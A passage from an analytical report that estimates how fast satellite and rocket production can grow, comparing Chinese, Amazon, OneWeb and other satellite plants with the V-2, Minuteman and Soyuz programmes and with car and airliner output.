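In July 2026 a Chinese team caught the first stage of a Long March 10B in a net at sea. On 19 August LandSpace landed a Zhuque-3 first stage on legs, the country's first recovery on land, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). An attempt in December 2025 had failed in the last phase of the landing. LandSpace aimed to refly a recovered stage within six months, according to Newsbeast's *Νέα εποχή για το κινεζικό διαστημικό πρόγραμμα* (2026). One such reflight would still be well short of routine reuse. SpaceX needed about eight years to go from its first booster landing to nearly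 a hundred launches a year.

### Built ahead of the rockets, or built for local governments?

On one reading, China has built satellite factories before its rockets are ready, and the factories will quickly come into full use once its boosters can be reused. Aviation Week's *China's Electronics Industry Could Upend America's Lead In Space* takes this view, describing the lack of a reusable rocket as a bottleneck that is holding back a huge electronics industry. Satellites need many of the same circuit boards and antennas as phones and cars, and SatNet's launches rose from one group to 16 in a year after its managers changed. The 2026 Qianfan launches may also support this view. If the true number of satellites launched is near 270, it rose fivefold when more rockets became available, so the factories must have had stock or been able to speed up. If it is near 110, it only doubled.

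Launching 4,050 satellites a year by 2029 would require the annual number to double every 14 months from its 2025 level. SpaceX's satellite output has taken three to four years to double, though it started from a higher base.

Capacity figures may instead mostly serve local industrial policy. In April 2025, the Shanghai Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市关于加快培育商业航天先进制造业集群的若干措施* (2025) set 2027 targets of capacity to build 1,000 satellites and 100 commercial rockets a year, within an industry worth about 100 billion yuan. A year later, Hello Space's survey credited the city with ten plants and a capacity of 970 satellites a year. Shanghai had nearly met its satellite target on paper, although its plants can only have built a fraction of that number.

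Officials elsewhere have similar reasons to want big numbers. Curcio (2025), in testimony to a US congressional commission, listed local subsidies, including a one-time payment of a million yuan for growing in scale. Jinan Iron and Steel Group controls a satellite base in its home city. Rocket companies have their own incentive, because the Shanghai Stock Exchange, in its *上海证券交易所发行上市审核规则适用指引第9号*, asks those that want to list before earning much revenue to argue that they can mass-produce.

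Each reading is probably true of some plants. Lines such as CAST's in Tianjin already supply a customer that wants more satellites, and they could increase output quickly if more rockets were available. A plant in a city with no constellation to supply may never reach full capacity. The 2025 figure of 371 satellites is the right baseline, and 4,050 is an untested ceiling.

SatNet's goal of 900 satellites in 2027 could help test whether the claimed factory capacity is real. At nine satellites per rocket, the goal would take 100 launches, more than China makes in a year for all purposes at its present pace. If SatNet misses the goal, a growing stock of finished satellites would show that factories were building them faster than rockets could launch them, while rockets left waiting for satellites would show that the factories lacked the claimed capacity.

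## Reading output from OneWeb, Amazon and smaller satellite makers

SpaceX can run its Redmond plant near capacity because it also owns the rockets that launch the satellites and the network that uses them. Other Western makers depend on outside customers, suppliers or launch companies, so their output often doesn't show how fast their factories could work. Amazon has built more than 1,000 satellites and launched fewer than half of them. The Florida factory that built the OneWeb network ran short of work once the network was complete.

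### OneWeb in Florida

OneWeb planned to provide internet access from about 650 satellites, each weighing about 150 kg. *Florida factory to mass-produce satellites at record pace* (Clark, 2016) reports that in April 2016 the company announced a factory just outside NASA's Kennedy Space Center that would build up to 15 satellites a week. At that rate, it could have built the whole network in ten months. OneWeb ran the plant as a joint venture with Airbus, the European aircraft and satellite maker, and it opened in 2019.

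OneWeb launched about 280 satellites in 2021, its busiest year, or five to six a week. By the end of 2024 it had launched about 650, and another 36 remained at the Baikonur launch site in Kazakhstan after Russia stopped launching for the company in 2022. If the Florida plant built nearly all of these between mid-2019 and spring 2023, it averaged about 3.5 a week, less than a quarter of the 2016 figure. The plant may have worked faster for short periods, since the joint venture said it could build two a day.

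A lack of money and rockets probably limited the plant's output more than how fast it could build satellites. OneWeb went bankrupt in March 2020 and launched nothing for nine months, until after the British government and the Indian company Bharti had bought it. In 2022 it lost access to Russian rockets and had to book launches on SpaceX and Indian rockets.

OneWeb had launched enough satellites for global coverage by March 2023 and then needed very few new ones. Airbus took full ownership of the plant in 2024 and turned to other customers, mainly US military contractors, who order dozens of satellites at a time. Eutelsat, the French operator that merged with OneWeb, has since ordered 440 replacements from Airbus, which is building them in Toulouse, France, rather than at the plant. SatNews' *Amazon Leo Scheduled to Launch 40 Satellites on ULA Vulcan Rocket* (2026) also lists a launch of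 32 of these replacements, planned for 30 November.

Any factory that fills a network quickly will face the same drop in demand. A network of N satellites that each last L years needs N/L replacements a year. A factory that filled the network in F years was building N/F a year, so its output then falls to F/L of the earlier rate. If OneWeb's satellites last eight years, for example, the network needs about 80 replacements a year, a tenth of the annual output planned in 2016.

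### Amazon's factory in Kirkland

Amazon's network, called Project Kuiper until November 2025 and Amazon Leo since, will have 3,232 satellites in its first generation. Amazon moved into an empty building in Kirkland, near Seattle, in December 2022 and turned it into a factory in 15 months. When the plant opened in 2024, Amazon put its peak capacity at five satellites a day. In March 2026 it gave a figure of 30 a week, which equals five a day over a six-day week.

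Amazon's satellite production started late and slowly. According to New Space Economy, Amazon told the regulator that redesign work prompted by its 2023 prototypes had delayed mass production by nine months. In Infobae's *Amazon construyó el satélite 1.000 de su red Leo* (2026), Amazon's production chief, Paul Palcisco, explained that the factory needed changes as soon as it opened because Amazon had built it while still designing the satellite. The first 27 satellites took six months. *Amazon builds 1,000th satellite, says space internet service is weeks away* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the plant was making 27 a week and had finished its 1,000th.

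Part of the improvement came from faster testing, as Amazon borrowed methods from consumer electronics and cut checks from weeks to hours. It also added workers. In 2024 it aimed for 200 manufacturing jobs at the plant. By October 2026 more than 500 engineers and technicians worked there, and the plant had run up to 20 hours a day, according to The Vanguard USA's *Amazon Leo passes 1,000 satellites built, plans 2026 service* (2026). The two job figures may not cover the same roles, but Amazon seems to have needed at least twice as many workers as it planned. At 27 satellites a week, 500 workers would build just under three satellites per worker per year.

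The plant hasn't averaged 27 a week for long. By mid-March 2026 Amazon had launched more than 200 satellites, stacked more than 200 others in Florida and was preparing another load in French Guiana, so it had built at least 430. It built no more than about 570 in the 30 weeks from then to early October, an average of at most 19 a week, or 63% of capacity. Amazon said in March that it was adjusting its weekly targets to suit the availability of rockets. Each satellite weighs more than 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg), so 19 a week is roughly 450 tonnes a year, about a fifth of what Redmond makes at full rate.

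### Rockets and the regulator's deadline

Amazon had put 396 satellites in orbit by early October. On 15 November a Vulcan rocket failed and destroyed 40 more. Nine days later Europe's Ariane 6 launched 36, which brought the number in orbit to 432, according to 72news.ru's *Европейская ракета Ariane 6 вывела на орбиту 36 спутников связи Amazon* (2026). The factory had built at least 1,000 satellites by then, so more than 520 were still on the ground. An estimate of Amazon's output based on launches alone would therefore have missed more than half of it. This is also a reason for caution about the low utilisation of Chinese plants, since outsiders can't count the satellites those plants have in storage.

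The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had required Amazon to launch half the network, 1,616 satellites, by 30 July 2026. In June Amazon had 331 in orbit, according to TechSpot's *Amazon just got a reprieve* (2026). The company had asked in January for two more years, blaming a shortage of rockets. The FCC waived the deadline but attached a penalty, according to Stan's *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* (2026). Until March 2028, satellites that Amazon launches after the missed deadline lose priority in using radio spectrum, so they must avoid interfering with Starlink.

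Amazon can regain its priority from October 2027 if it proves it has built the hardware and booked the launches, according to Stanciuc. That gives it a reason to keep building satellites it can't yet launch, so some of Kirkland's output in 2026 may be due more to the FCC's terms than to immediate need.

The deadline for the full network is still 30 July 2029. To meet it, Amazon must put another 2,800 satellites in orbit in about 139 weeks, or 20 a week. It has averaged about five a week since its launches began in April 2025, so launches would have to speed up fourfold. The Kirkland factory is already fast enough, because with 520 satellites in storage it needs to make only about 16 a week.

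Canales (2026) argues in *Without Vulcan, Amazon Leo's Booked Launches Can't Finish the Constellation by 2029* that Amazon can't meet the deadline if Vulcan stays out of service. The bookings listed in Mediasat's *Ariane 6 Launches 36 More Amazon Leo Internet Satellites* (2026) support this. Amazon has 20 Ariane flights left at about 36 satellites each and 24 New Glenn flights at 48. The ten Falcon 9 flights it added in late 2025 would carry about 24 each. Together, these flights could carry about 2,100 satellites, which is 700 too few. New Glenn also won't fly again before January 2027.

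On 2 December Amazon (2026) nevertheless announced a second, much larger factory, at the Port of Seattle, which it says will more than triple its production capacity. The new plant is meant for later generations of satellites. Without those generations, Kirkland would have the same problem as OneWeb's factory, because if first-generation satellites last seven years, replacing them would take about nine a week, less than a third of Kirkland's capacity.

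### A doubling time of two months

The two-month doubling time mentioned earlier comes from Kirkland, where output rose from one satellite a month to tens a week, or roughly 100 a month, in about 13 months to May 2026. The next table extends that rate.

| Date | Projected satellites a month | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 100 | starting point |
| October 2026 | 570 | Amazon was making about 117 |
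| May 2027 | 6,400 | more than Redmond makes in a year |
| May 2028 | 410,000 | over 2 million tonnes of satellites a year |
| January 2030 | 420 million | more tonnes a year than the world's steel output |

After five months, the projection was almost five times too high. By then the plant was making close to 30 satellites a week, the rate Amazon had built it for.

The two-month doubling time also depends on how one counts the first few satellites. GeekWire quoted Rajeev Badyal, who runs Amazon Leo, as recalling "one satellite a month, and that was 24/7". But Amazon said in October that the plant was making three or four a month before its first launch, and 27 in six months is 4.5 a month. Growth from 4.5 a month in about January 2025 to 117 in October 2026 gives a doubling time of four and a half months. Over two years, output would double 12 times at the two-month rate and a little over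 five times at the slower rate, so the two projections for 2028 differ by a factor of about 100.

The time Amazon needs to open and fill a whole factory is a better guide. Kirkland took almost four years to go from an empty building to 27 satellites a week. If the Seattle plant takes as long and triples capacity, Amazon's capacity will double about every 2.4 years. Amazon now has experienced staff and suppliers, which should help, but this time it also has to put up the building. The 2.4-year estimate is close to the 2.2-year doubling time found for Starlink's tonnage, although neither is precise.

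### Planet, Rocket Lab, York and Millennium

The San Francisco company Planet photographs the Earth with satellites called Doves, which weigh about 5 kg. In 2018 it said its plant could build up to 40 a week. In recent years it has usually launched 36 at a time, once or twice a year, so at full speed the plant could make a year's supply in two weeks. Planet is its own main customer, and it needs only about 70 new satellites a year to maintain a fleet of about 200 that last three years each. Doves also make satellite counts misleading because they are so light. The 500 or more that Planet has launched weigh about 2.5 tonnes in total, less than five Starlinks.

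Military orders set the pace for the other three companies. The Space Development Agency, part of the US Space Force, buys batches of satellites that relay data and track missiles. York Space Systems won an order for 42 in 2022 and another for 62 in 2023. Rocket Lab, which also makes the small Electron rocket, won a $515 million order for 18 in January 2024 and an order for 18 more in December 2025. SpaceX's Redmond factory would take two weeks to build 140 satellites, the total of these four orders, at its usual pace. However, each of Rocket Lab's first 18 costs the government about $29 million and carries more specialised equipment than a Starlink satellite.

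York's first 21 satellites from the 2022 order flew in September 2025, a year later than the agency had planned. York had a firm order and a rocket was available, but parts arrived late, which caused most of the delay.

Boeing's Millennium Space Systems is building 12 missile-warning satellites for the Space Force, due in 2027. Boeing (2026) aims to deliver 26 satellites this year from all its lines, more than double its 2025 output, which was its highest since 2000. It therefore delivered at most 12 in 2025. Growing from 12 to 26 in a year would mean doubling in about 11 months, but if six satellites slipped into January, the doubling time would be 16 months. Totals this small depend on when individual customers take delivery, so the growth rate is of little use in a projection.

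### Telling the limits apart

Finished satellites in storage suggest that the maker is short of rockets, as at Kirkland. A maker whose line stands idle between batches, with nothing in storage and no late deliveries, is short of orders. If a maker has firm orders and available rockets but still delivers late, the cause is either the supply of parts or problems in the factory, and details of the delay are needed to tell which.

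| Maker | Claimed capacity a year | Evidence of output | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneWeb and Airbus, Florida | 780 (2016 plan) | about 280 launched in 2021 | money and rockets until 2023, then orders |
| Amazon, Kirkland | 1,560 | up to 1,000 a year in 2026 | rockets |
| Planet | 2,080 (2018) | about 36–72 launched a year | orders |
| York | not compared here | 21 launched three and a half years after the order | parts |
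| Rocket Lab | not compared here | two military orders of 18 | probably orders |
| Boeing, including Millennium | 26 (2026 target, not a capacity) | 12 at most in 2025 | orders, possibly parts |

What limits a production line's output can change over time. Redesigns and slow testing held Kirkland back in 2024 and early 2025, and a shortage of rocket launches has held it back since. If Amazon's launches catch up, orders could become the limit by the end of the decade.

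What limits a line's output also affects how to use its rate in a forecast. Someone who expects AI to create almost unlimited demand for satellites should use the highest rate the line has sustained, because new orders could bring that output back if the staff and tools are still there. For Kirkland, that is about 19 satellites a week today and perhaps 27 if rockets were available. But filling idle capacity gives only a one-time increase. Raising Kirkland from 19 a week to its full capacity of 30 is about two-thirds of a doubling, and any growth after that needs new factories.

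## Using past rocket and missile programmes as a check on speed

Governments at war or preparing for one have ordered large rockets in the hundreds or thousands. Germany built about 5,900 V-2 missiles on one production line in 15 months. The United States put 1,000 Minuteman missiles into silos in under five years, and the Soviet Union built 55 to 60 Soyuz-type rockets a year around 1980. These rates can show whether SpaceX's production of 165 Falcon upper stages a year is close to any limit.

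### The V-2

The V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, had one liquid-fuelled engine and carried a one-tonne warhead about 320 km. Its designers set its performance targets in 1937 and first flew it successfully in October 1942, and Hitler ordered mass production that December. British bombers hit the development site at Peenemünde in August 1943, so the government moved assembly into tunnels near Nordhausen, in central Germany. The new plant, Mittelwerk, began assembling missiles at the end of 1943.

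| Month | V-2s built at the Mittelwerk |
|---|---|
| January 1944 | 50 |
| March 1944 | 170 |
| May 1944 | 437 |
| July 1944 | 86 |
| September 1944 | 629 |
| November 1944 | 662 |
| January 1945 | 690 |
| March 1945 | 490 |

These figures come from *German V-Weapon*, an enthusiasts' web page, but they are consistent with more reliable sources. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Mittelbau Main Camp* gives output as 600 to 700 a month from September 1944.

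From January to May 1944, the plant's V-2 output doubled every five or six weeks, but it then fell by 80% between May and July. The museum attributes the disruption to political interference, prompted by the missile's slow development, and to an aircraft company that took over more than 40% of the tunnels. Had the early pace continued, the plant would have been building 33,000 missiles a month by January 1945, almost 50 times what it actually built. Over the whole period from January to September 1944, the doubling time was 2.2 months. Output then stayed nearly flat at an average of 618 missiles a month, or about 7,400 a year. An empty V-2 without its warhead weighed about 2.8 tonnes, so the plant was building rockets at a rate of about 21,000 tonnes a year.

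The army wanted 900 missiles a month and the company had a contract for 12,000, so a lack of orders did not cause the shortfall. Bombing disrupted the suppliers. The V-2's combustion chambers, pumps and many of its valves were also not interchangeable, as Grigorieff explains in *The Mittelwerk/Mittelbau/Camp Dora*. Workers had to match them for each missile and test-fire every engine before final assembly, and many prisoners spent their shifts filing and remachining parts to make them fit.

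About 5,000 prisoners and 2,500 other workers each worked 72 hours a week, which comes to roughly 3,800 hours of labour per missile at the average production rate of the last seven months. If the workforce was already that large in May 1944, each missile took about 5,500 hours that month. Neither figure includes work by suppliers or by the people who dug the tunnels. The price of a missile fell from 100,000 to 50,000 Reichsmarks between January 1944 and March 1945.

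Many of the missiles didn't work. In tests up to mid-March 1944, only four of the 26 that launched successfully came down in the target area. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *V-2 with Meillerwagen* says that around 15% were never launched and that many broke up or exploded in the air. It counts 2,639 that came down in England or on the Continent, about 83% of the roughly 3,200 that Germany fired. These figures suggest that some 30% of the finished missiles either never flew or never arrived, a failure rate too high for SpaceX to sell launches on an upper stage that had it.

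### Forced labour at the Mittelwerk

The plant opened within four months because the SS supplied prisoners and did not care whether they survived. Amazon, by comparison, took 15 months to convert an empty building in Kirkland. The prisoners blasted and cleared the tunnels by hand, and thousands slept there in rock dust with almost no water. By the start of April 1944, nearly 6,000 had died or been shipped to other camps to die, according to the Holocaust Memorial Museum. By then the plant had delivered about 300 missiles.

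Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 deaths to V-2 production at the site, about twice as many people as the missile killed. That is 1.7 deaths for every missile built. Grigorieff gives six per missile, but he counts deaths across the whole camp system, and Neufeld attributes most of the additional deaths to a programme to dig underground aircraft factories. Neufeld also thinks V-2 work at other sites may have killed up to 10,000 more people.

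The time the Germans took to open the plant is therefore no evidence of how fast a lawful builder could open one. The assembly rate is still some evidence of how many rockets one line can produce, although it too depended on 72-hour weeks under threat of hanging.

### Minuteman

Minuteman was an American nuclear missile with three solid-fuel stages, which crews could leave in an underground silo for years and launch at short notice. The propellant in a solid-fuel stage is a rubbery mixture of fuel and oxidiser cast inside the casing, so the stage needs no pumps, propellant valves or separate tanks. A solid-fuel motor can burn only once, so makers inspect each one and test-fire only samples, whereas every Raptor has to go through a test stand.

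Industry began work on Minuteman in 1958, according to the National Museum of the US Air Force's *Boeing LGM-30A Minuteman IA*. The government overlapped steps that a cautious buyer would take one after another. In April 1959 the defence secretary ordered the programme to finish a year early, according to *Minuteman I Test*. His department authorised the first 150 missiles in March 1960, almost a year before a complete missile flew. Boeing had planned 18 launches of mock-up missiles from silos, but the Air Force stopped after eight because they had gone so well.

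The Air Force also had launch sites ready early, accepting the first ten silos at Malmstrom, Montana, in December 1961, seven months before the first production missile left for the base (University of Arkansas Press, *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology*, 2016). Malmstrom had all 150 of its missiles by July 1963 (Spaceline, *Minuteman I Fact Sheet*), so the first year's deliveries averaged at least 12 a month. Boeing finished the last Minuteman I in May 1965 (Hill Air Force Base, *Minuteman II and the beginning of Hill AFB's ICBM support*). The Air Force deployed 800 Minuteman I missiles in all, so the other 650 took about 23 months, or 28 a month.

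The doubling time between those two periods was about 15 months. Like launch counts, counts of deployed missiles give a minimum for output, because they leave out the missiles Boeing built for test flights. Both rates are averages over a year or more, so output in the busiest month was probably above 28.

Several companies had to expand at once to reach that rate:

- Thiokol made the first stage in Utah, Aerojet the second in California and Hercules the third in Utah.
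- Autonetics made the guidance system in California, and Avco the re-entry vehicle that carried the warhead.
- Boeing put the missiles together at a 790-acre (3.2 square km) plant on Hill Air Force Base in Utah, according to the National Park Service.

Thiokol and Hercules already had plants in Utah. A Minuteman I weighed about 29 tonnes, of which perhaps 25 were propellant, so 340 missiles a year needed about 8,500 tonnes of propellant. The hardware came to only about 1,200 tonnes a year.

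Boeing had nearly 12,000 people on the programme at the start of 1960 and, by its own count, 39,700 at the peak. The peak works out to almost 120 Boeing employees for each missile delivered in a year, but many of them were building silos or maintaining missiles already in service. At the commonly quoted unit cost of $7 million, the 1,000 missiles would have cost $7 billion. The unit cost is quoted without a price year, and it is unclear whether it covers the silos.

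Minuteman production slowed because the Air Force had all the missiles it wanted. It had planned up to 1,600 but settled on 1,000, which were in place by April 1967. Boeing then built newer versions to replace the old ones, and by 1975 no Minuteman I remained in the silos. Replacing 1,000 missiles over about ten years takes roughly 100 a year, less than a third of the earlier rate. Production at OneWeb's Florida factory also fell when its satellite network was complete.

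### The R-7 and Soyuz

The Soviet Union developed the R-7 as a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October 1953 the government raised the required warhead mass to 5.5 tonnes, so the designers had to rework the rocket. Among other changes, they replaced the single large engine in each section with shorter engines of smaller diameter, according to Astronautix's *R-7*. The redesigned rocket was far too big to be a practical weapon but well suited to reaching orbit. It launched the first satellite in 1957, and rockets of the same family, now called Soyuz, still fly.

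A factory in Samara has built the Soyuz rocket family since 1959. Its head said in 2024 that it had produced 12 versions, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *The Soyuz rocket family*. Output peaked at 55 to 60 rockets a year in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the Soyuz-U version alone flew 47 times in 1979. The Soviet Union attempted nine orbital launches with the family in 1960, which implies that annual output doubled every seven or eight years on average over the next two decades. The true doubling time may be longer, because the 1960 count leaves out R-7s that the factory built as missiles.

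The works could keep up this rate partly because the rocket changed little. Each rocket has four similar boosters around a central core, so the works built one design of tank and engine section four times per rocket. It also had a trained workforce and machinery for large light-metal structures from its time as an aircraft factory.

Orders were just as important. Many Soviet spy satellites took photographs on film, dropped the film back to Earth and ended their missions within about two weeks, so the military needed a new satellite and rocket every few days.

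Even a serious accident did not stop production. In March 1980 a rocket exploded during fuelling at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, and put the pad out of use for three years. Astronautix's *Soyuz-U-PVB* gives 18 deaths, but most later accounts give 48. In response, engineers developed a version with better fire protection, and the Soviet Union and then Russia flew 345 of them between 1984 and 2012.

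### The RD-107 and RD-108 engines

Each booster has one RD-107 engine and the core has one RD-108, which is nearly the same design. Each engine has four combustion chambers that share one turbopump, so the maker produces many copies of a modest-sized chamber. At the peak, 55 to 60 rockets a year used 275 to 300 of these engines, with 1,100 to 1,200 chambers. Kuznetsov, a Samara company that also builds aircraft engines, makes both models.

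SpaceX, the leading American engine producer, made about 240 to 310 Merlins in 2025, by the estimate given earlier. That is only about as many engines as one Soviet city built per year 45 years ago, and a Merlin has about the same thrust as an RD-107. SpaceX gets far more launches from its engines because it reuses the nine on each booster.

The RD-107 and RD-108 also have one of the longest production runs of any rocket engine, at nearly 70 years. The rocket family they power has flown more than 1,900 times, using over 9,500 engines. Output did not grow with that experience. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia had less money for launches and its satellites lasted longer, and by the late 1990s the rockets flew only 10 to 15 times a year. Orbital Radar lists about a dozen Soyuz launches in 2026 up to 17 September, a pace of 16 or 17 a year, which at five engines each requires about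 80 engines a year.

Production may have fallen further since. *Soyuz rocket producer hit* (Zak, 2026) collects eyewitness reports that missiles struck the Samara rocket works on 15 August 2026. Three Soyuz launches followed within five weeks, but they almost certainly used rockets finished before the attack, so any effect on production may not appear in launch counts for months.

### Against Falcon upper stages

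The tonnages below exclude propellant and warheads. They assume 2.8 tonnes for a V-2, 3.6 for a Minuteman I, 25 for a Soyuz and 4 for a Falcon upper stage. The last three figures are approximate.

| | V-2 | Minuteman I | R-7 and Soyuz | Falcon upper stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of design | 1937 | 1958 | 1954 | 2005 |
| Years to peak rate | 8 | 6 | about 25 | 20 |
| Peak units a year | 7,400 (run rate) | 340 | 55–60 | 165 |
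| Doubling time in the ramp | 2.2 months | 15 months | 7–8 years | 2.6 years |
| Tonnes a year | 21,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 660 |
| What ended the growth | ill-fitting parts and bombed suppliers | target reached | lower demand | move to Starship |

The Mittelwerk built 45 times as many rockets a year as SpaceX builds upper stages, and over 30 times as much by weight. The Samara works made about twice the tonnage of Falcon upper stages. Adding SpaceX's eight new boosters of 2025, at about 25 tonnes each, brings Falcon to roughly 860 tonnes, still well below Samara's output. So SpaceX's production is far below what a country can achieve when it gives rockets high enough priority.

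SpaceX needs much less new hardware for each tonne it launches than the Soyuz programme did in the 1970s. It put 2,213 tonnes into orbit in 2025 with those 860 tonnes of new rocket. A 1970s Soyuz carried at most about seven tonnes, so 57 of them lifted at most about 400 tonnes and used up 1,400 tonnes of hardware.

SpaceX aims to build one Starship a day. If an empty ship weighs 120 tonnes, that comes to about 44,000 tonnes a year, roughly double the V-2's rate, which Germany reached 21 months after ordering mass production, with 1940s tools and under bombing. The tonnage alone is therefore no reason to dismiss the goal. The heat shield and reuse are better reasons for doubt, since no missile needed either.

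These programmes are much less useful for estimating how long fast growth can last. None came near the ten doublings in a thousandfold increase. V-2 output doubled nearly four times and then stopped rising, Minuteman output doubled a little more than once after its first year, and Soyuz output doubled fewer than three times in two decades. Minuteman and Soyuz output stopped growing because the customer had enough, so we can't tell from them what would have happened with unlimited orders. Only the V-2's customer kept asking for more than it got, and V-2 output settled at about 70% of the target.

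### What carries over to space industry

A settled design helps production a great deal. The V-2 still had no complete parts list in mid-1944, when output collapsed, and production reached a high, steady rate only after that. Boeing changed Minuteman between batches, so each group of silos got nearly identical missiles. Starship output may well rise similarly once SpaceX stops changing the design.

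Building in parallel saved years on Minuteman, because three companies made the three stages while others dug the silos. But it wastes money if the design fails, and a private company can take that risk only if it can afford the loss. SpaceX does something similar by building Starfactory and new launch pads before Starship flies regularly.

Guaranteed orders may matter most. In all three programmes a government promised to take nearly everything the factories could make, so manufacturers could add production lines without waiting for customers. Starlink gives SpaceX a similar but weaker guarantee.

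Past missile programmes are a less useful guide to reliability. A V-2 engine ran for about a minute, and the army could fire another missile if one failed, while a Starlink satellite has to last three to five years.

Minuteman is closer to a satellite in this respect than the V-2 is. Its guidance system had to stay ready inside a sealed silo, perhaps for years. Autonetics therefore had to develop transistors and other parts up to a hundred times more reliable than any on the market, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1962 article *America's Strategic Ace in the Hole*. Missile output was rising towards 28 a month at the same time, which suggests that reliable electronics need not prevent a fast increase in production. But 28 a month is about 340 guidance systems a year, and Redmond's satellite line builds about that many satellites in five weeks.

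## Comparing space hardware with cars and aircraft

The V-2, Minuteman and Soyuz production lines were large for rockets but tiny compared with the car and airliner industries. The world's vehicle makers built 96.4 million cars, trucks and buses in 2025, and Boeing and Airbus delivered 1,393 airliners. SpaceX launched about 3,100 Starlink satellites that year, more than twice the number of airliners delivered, but the satellites' total weight was far less than that of either the airliners or the road vehicles.

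### A year's output of cars and airliners

The vehicle total comes from *Auto industry growth shifted east in 2025 amid global repositioning*, a release by OICA, the international association of vehicle makers. Passenger car output alone was 78.7 million, according to EUROMETAL's *Asia drives global car production growth*. OICA's *World Motor Vehicle Production by Country/Region and Type* (2026) puts output of all vehicles in 2019 at 91.9 million, so the industry has grown about 5% in six years. At that rate, output would take almost 90 years to double.

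Parts of the car industry grow much faster. Chinese factories built 16.6 million battery-powered and plug-in vehicles in 2025, 29% more than the year before. At that rate, output doubles every 2.7 years, slightly less than Starlink's three to four years, even though the starting output is thousands of times larger. Size alone doesn't prevent fast growth, although these makers could draw on existing car plants and suppliers.

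Airliner output is growing slowly even though airlines want more aircraft. Airbus (2026) delivered 793 in 2025, up 4% on 2024, and Boeing (2026) delivered 600. CAPA's *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026* (2026) put Airbus's backlog at 9,310 aircraft at the end of September 2026, which is nearly 11 years of work at its 2026 target of 870. Early in 2026 Airbus said the engine maker Pratt & Whitney was limiting production of its best-selling model. Khaleej Times' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026) reported that Airbus needed to deliver about 160 aircraft in December to reach 870, and that its record for a month is 138. Boeing delivered 524 in the first ten months of 2026 and has given up its goal of 500 737s for the year.

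### The tonnage comparison

We count the weight of each finished airliner without fuel, passengers or cargo. Boeing publishes its deliveries by model, and ch-aviation's *Airbus delivered 793 commercial jets in 2025* breaks down the Airbus total. The weights below are approximate averages for each family.

| Family | Delivered in 2025 | Empty weight (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A320 family | 607 | 48 | 29,100 |
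| Airbus A220 | 93 | 37 | 3,400 |
| Airbus A330 | 36 | 135 | 4,900 |
| Airbus A350 | 57 | 145 | 8,300 |
| Boeing 737 | 447 | 45 | 20,100 |
| Boeing 767 | 30 | 85 | 2,600 |
| Boeing 777 | 35 | 145 | 5,100 |
| Boeing 787 | 88 | 128 | 11,300 |
| **All** | **1,393** | **61** | **about 85,000** |

At a world average of 1.5 tonnes each, cars would total 118 million tonnes. The other 18 million vehicles, mostly vans, pickups and trucks, would add 35 to 50 million tonnes at two to three tonnes each.

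| | Tonnes in 2025 | Multiple of SpaceX's mass to orbit | Doublings needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX payloads | 2,213 | 1 | 0 |
| Airliners | 85,000 | 38 | 5.3 |
| Passenger cars | 118 million | 53,000 | 15.7 |

The world's car plants make 2,213 tonnes of cars in about ten minutes, and Boeing takes about six weeks to build the same weight of 737s. If the tonnage SpaceX launches doubled every 2.2 years, as Starlink's did between 2020 and early 2026, it would match today's airliner output in about 12 years and today's car output in about 35.

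Mass to orbit differs somewhat from factory output because it includes satellites and cargo that SpaceX carried for customers and leaves out the rockets. Adding the 860 tonnes of new Falcon stages that SpaceX built in 2025 brings the total to about 3,100 tonnes, which lowers the multiples to 28 and 38,000, a change of only half a doubling. Starlink terminals are a bigger omission. At the rate SpaceX reached by the end of 2025, a year's production would weigh roughly 26,000 tonnes, almost a third of the airliner total.

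### Value, labour and pace

| | Passenger car | Airliner | Starlink or Amazon satellite | Falcon upper stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units in 2025 | 78.7 million | 1,393 | about 3,100 (Starlink) | 165 |
| Mass of one (tonnes) | 1.5 | 61 | 0.575 (Starlink) | 4 |
| Value per kilogram | $25 | €1,200 (Airbus) | at most $2,300 (Starlink) | not published |
| Labour hours per unit | 20–30 | 150,000 (Boeing) | 640–900 (Amazon) | not published |
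| Labour hours per tonne | 13–20 | 2,300 | 1,400–2,000 | not published |
| Time between units | one minute at a busy plant | 20 hours (737) | 2.4 hours (Redmond) | 2.2 days |

The car value comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which puts the world car market at about $2.9 trillion a year, or $37,000 per car. Airbus had €36.7 billion in revenue from commercial aircraft in the first nine months of 2026 and delivered 547, which works out to €67 million per aircraft. The revenue includes services, so the true value per kilogram is somewhat below €1,200.

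SpaceX doesn't publish what a Starlink satellite costs, but its accounts give a rough ceiling. It spent $4.18 billion on capital investment in its connectivity business in 2025. If all of that went on the year's 3,100 satellites, each would cost $1.35 million, or about $2,300 per kilogram. Some must have paid for ground stations and factories, and probably for launches, so the actual figure is lower. Starlink satellites are therefore worth as much per kilogram as airliners, to within a factor of two or three. Military satellites cost far more per kilogram. Rocket Lab's $29 million satellites would cost $29,000 per kilogram even if they weighed a tonne each.

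The labour figures are even rougher. A car is usually estimated to take 20 to 30 hours of work in the carmaker's own plants. For Boeing, Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les livraisons d’avions commerciaux de Boeing en baisse conséquente en octobre* (2026) reported a planned cut of about 2,500 jobs, or 5% of the airliner division, which implies that the division employs about 50,000 people. At 1,800 hours a year each, that is 150,000 hours per airliner, including engineers and office staff. Amazon's range assumes 500 workers and either 27 or 19 satellites a week. All three estimates leave out suppliers' workers.

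Still, those errors are too small to explain the gap in labour per tonne between cars and the other two, satellites and airliners, which is about a hundredfold. Amazon's satellites take about as much labour per tonne as Boeing's airliners. The Mittelwerk's V-2s were in the same range, at about 1,400 hours per tonne (3,800 hours for 2.8 tonnes).

### What a tonne of satellite involves

The world handles tens of thousands of times more material in cars than in space hardware, so metal, floor space and heavy machinery aren't what makes space hardware scarce. But a tonne of satellite takes far more skilled work than a tonne of car.

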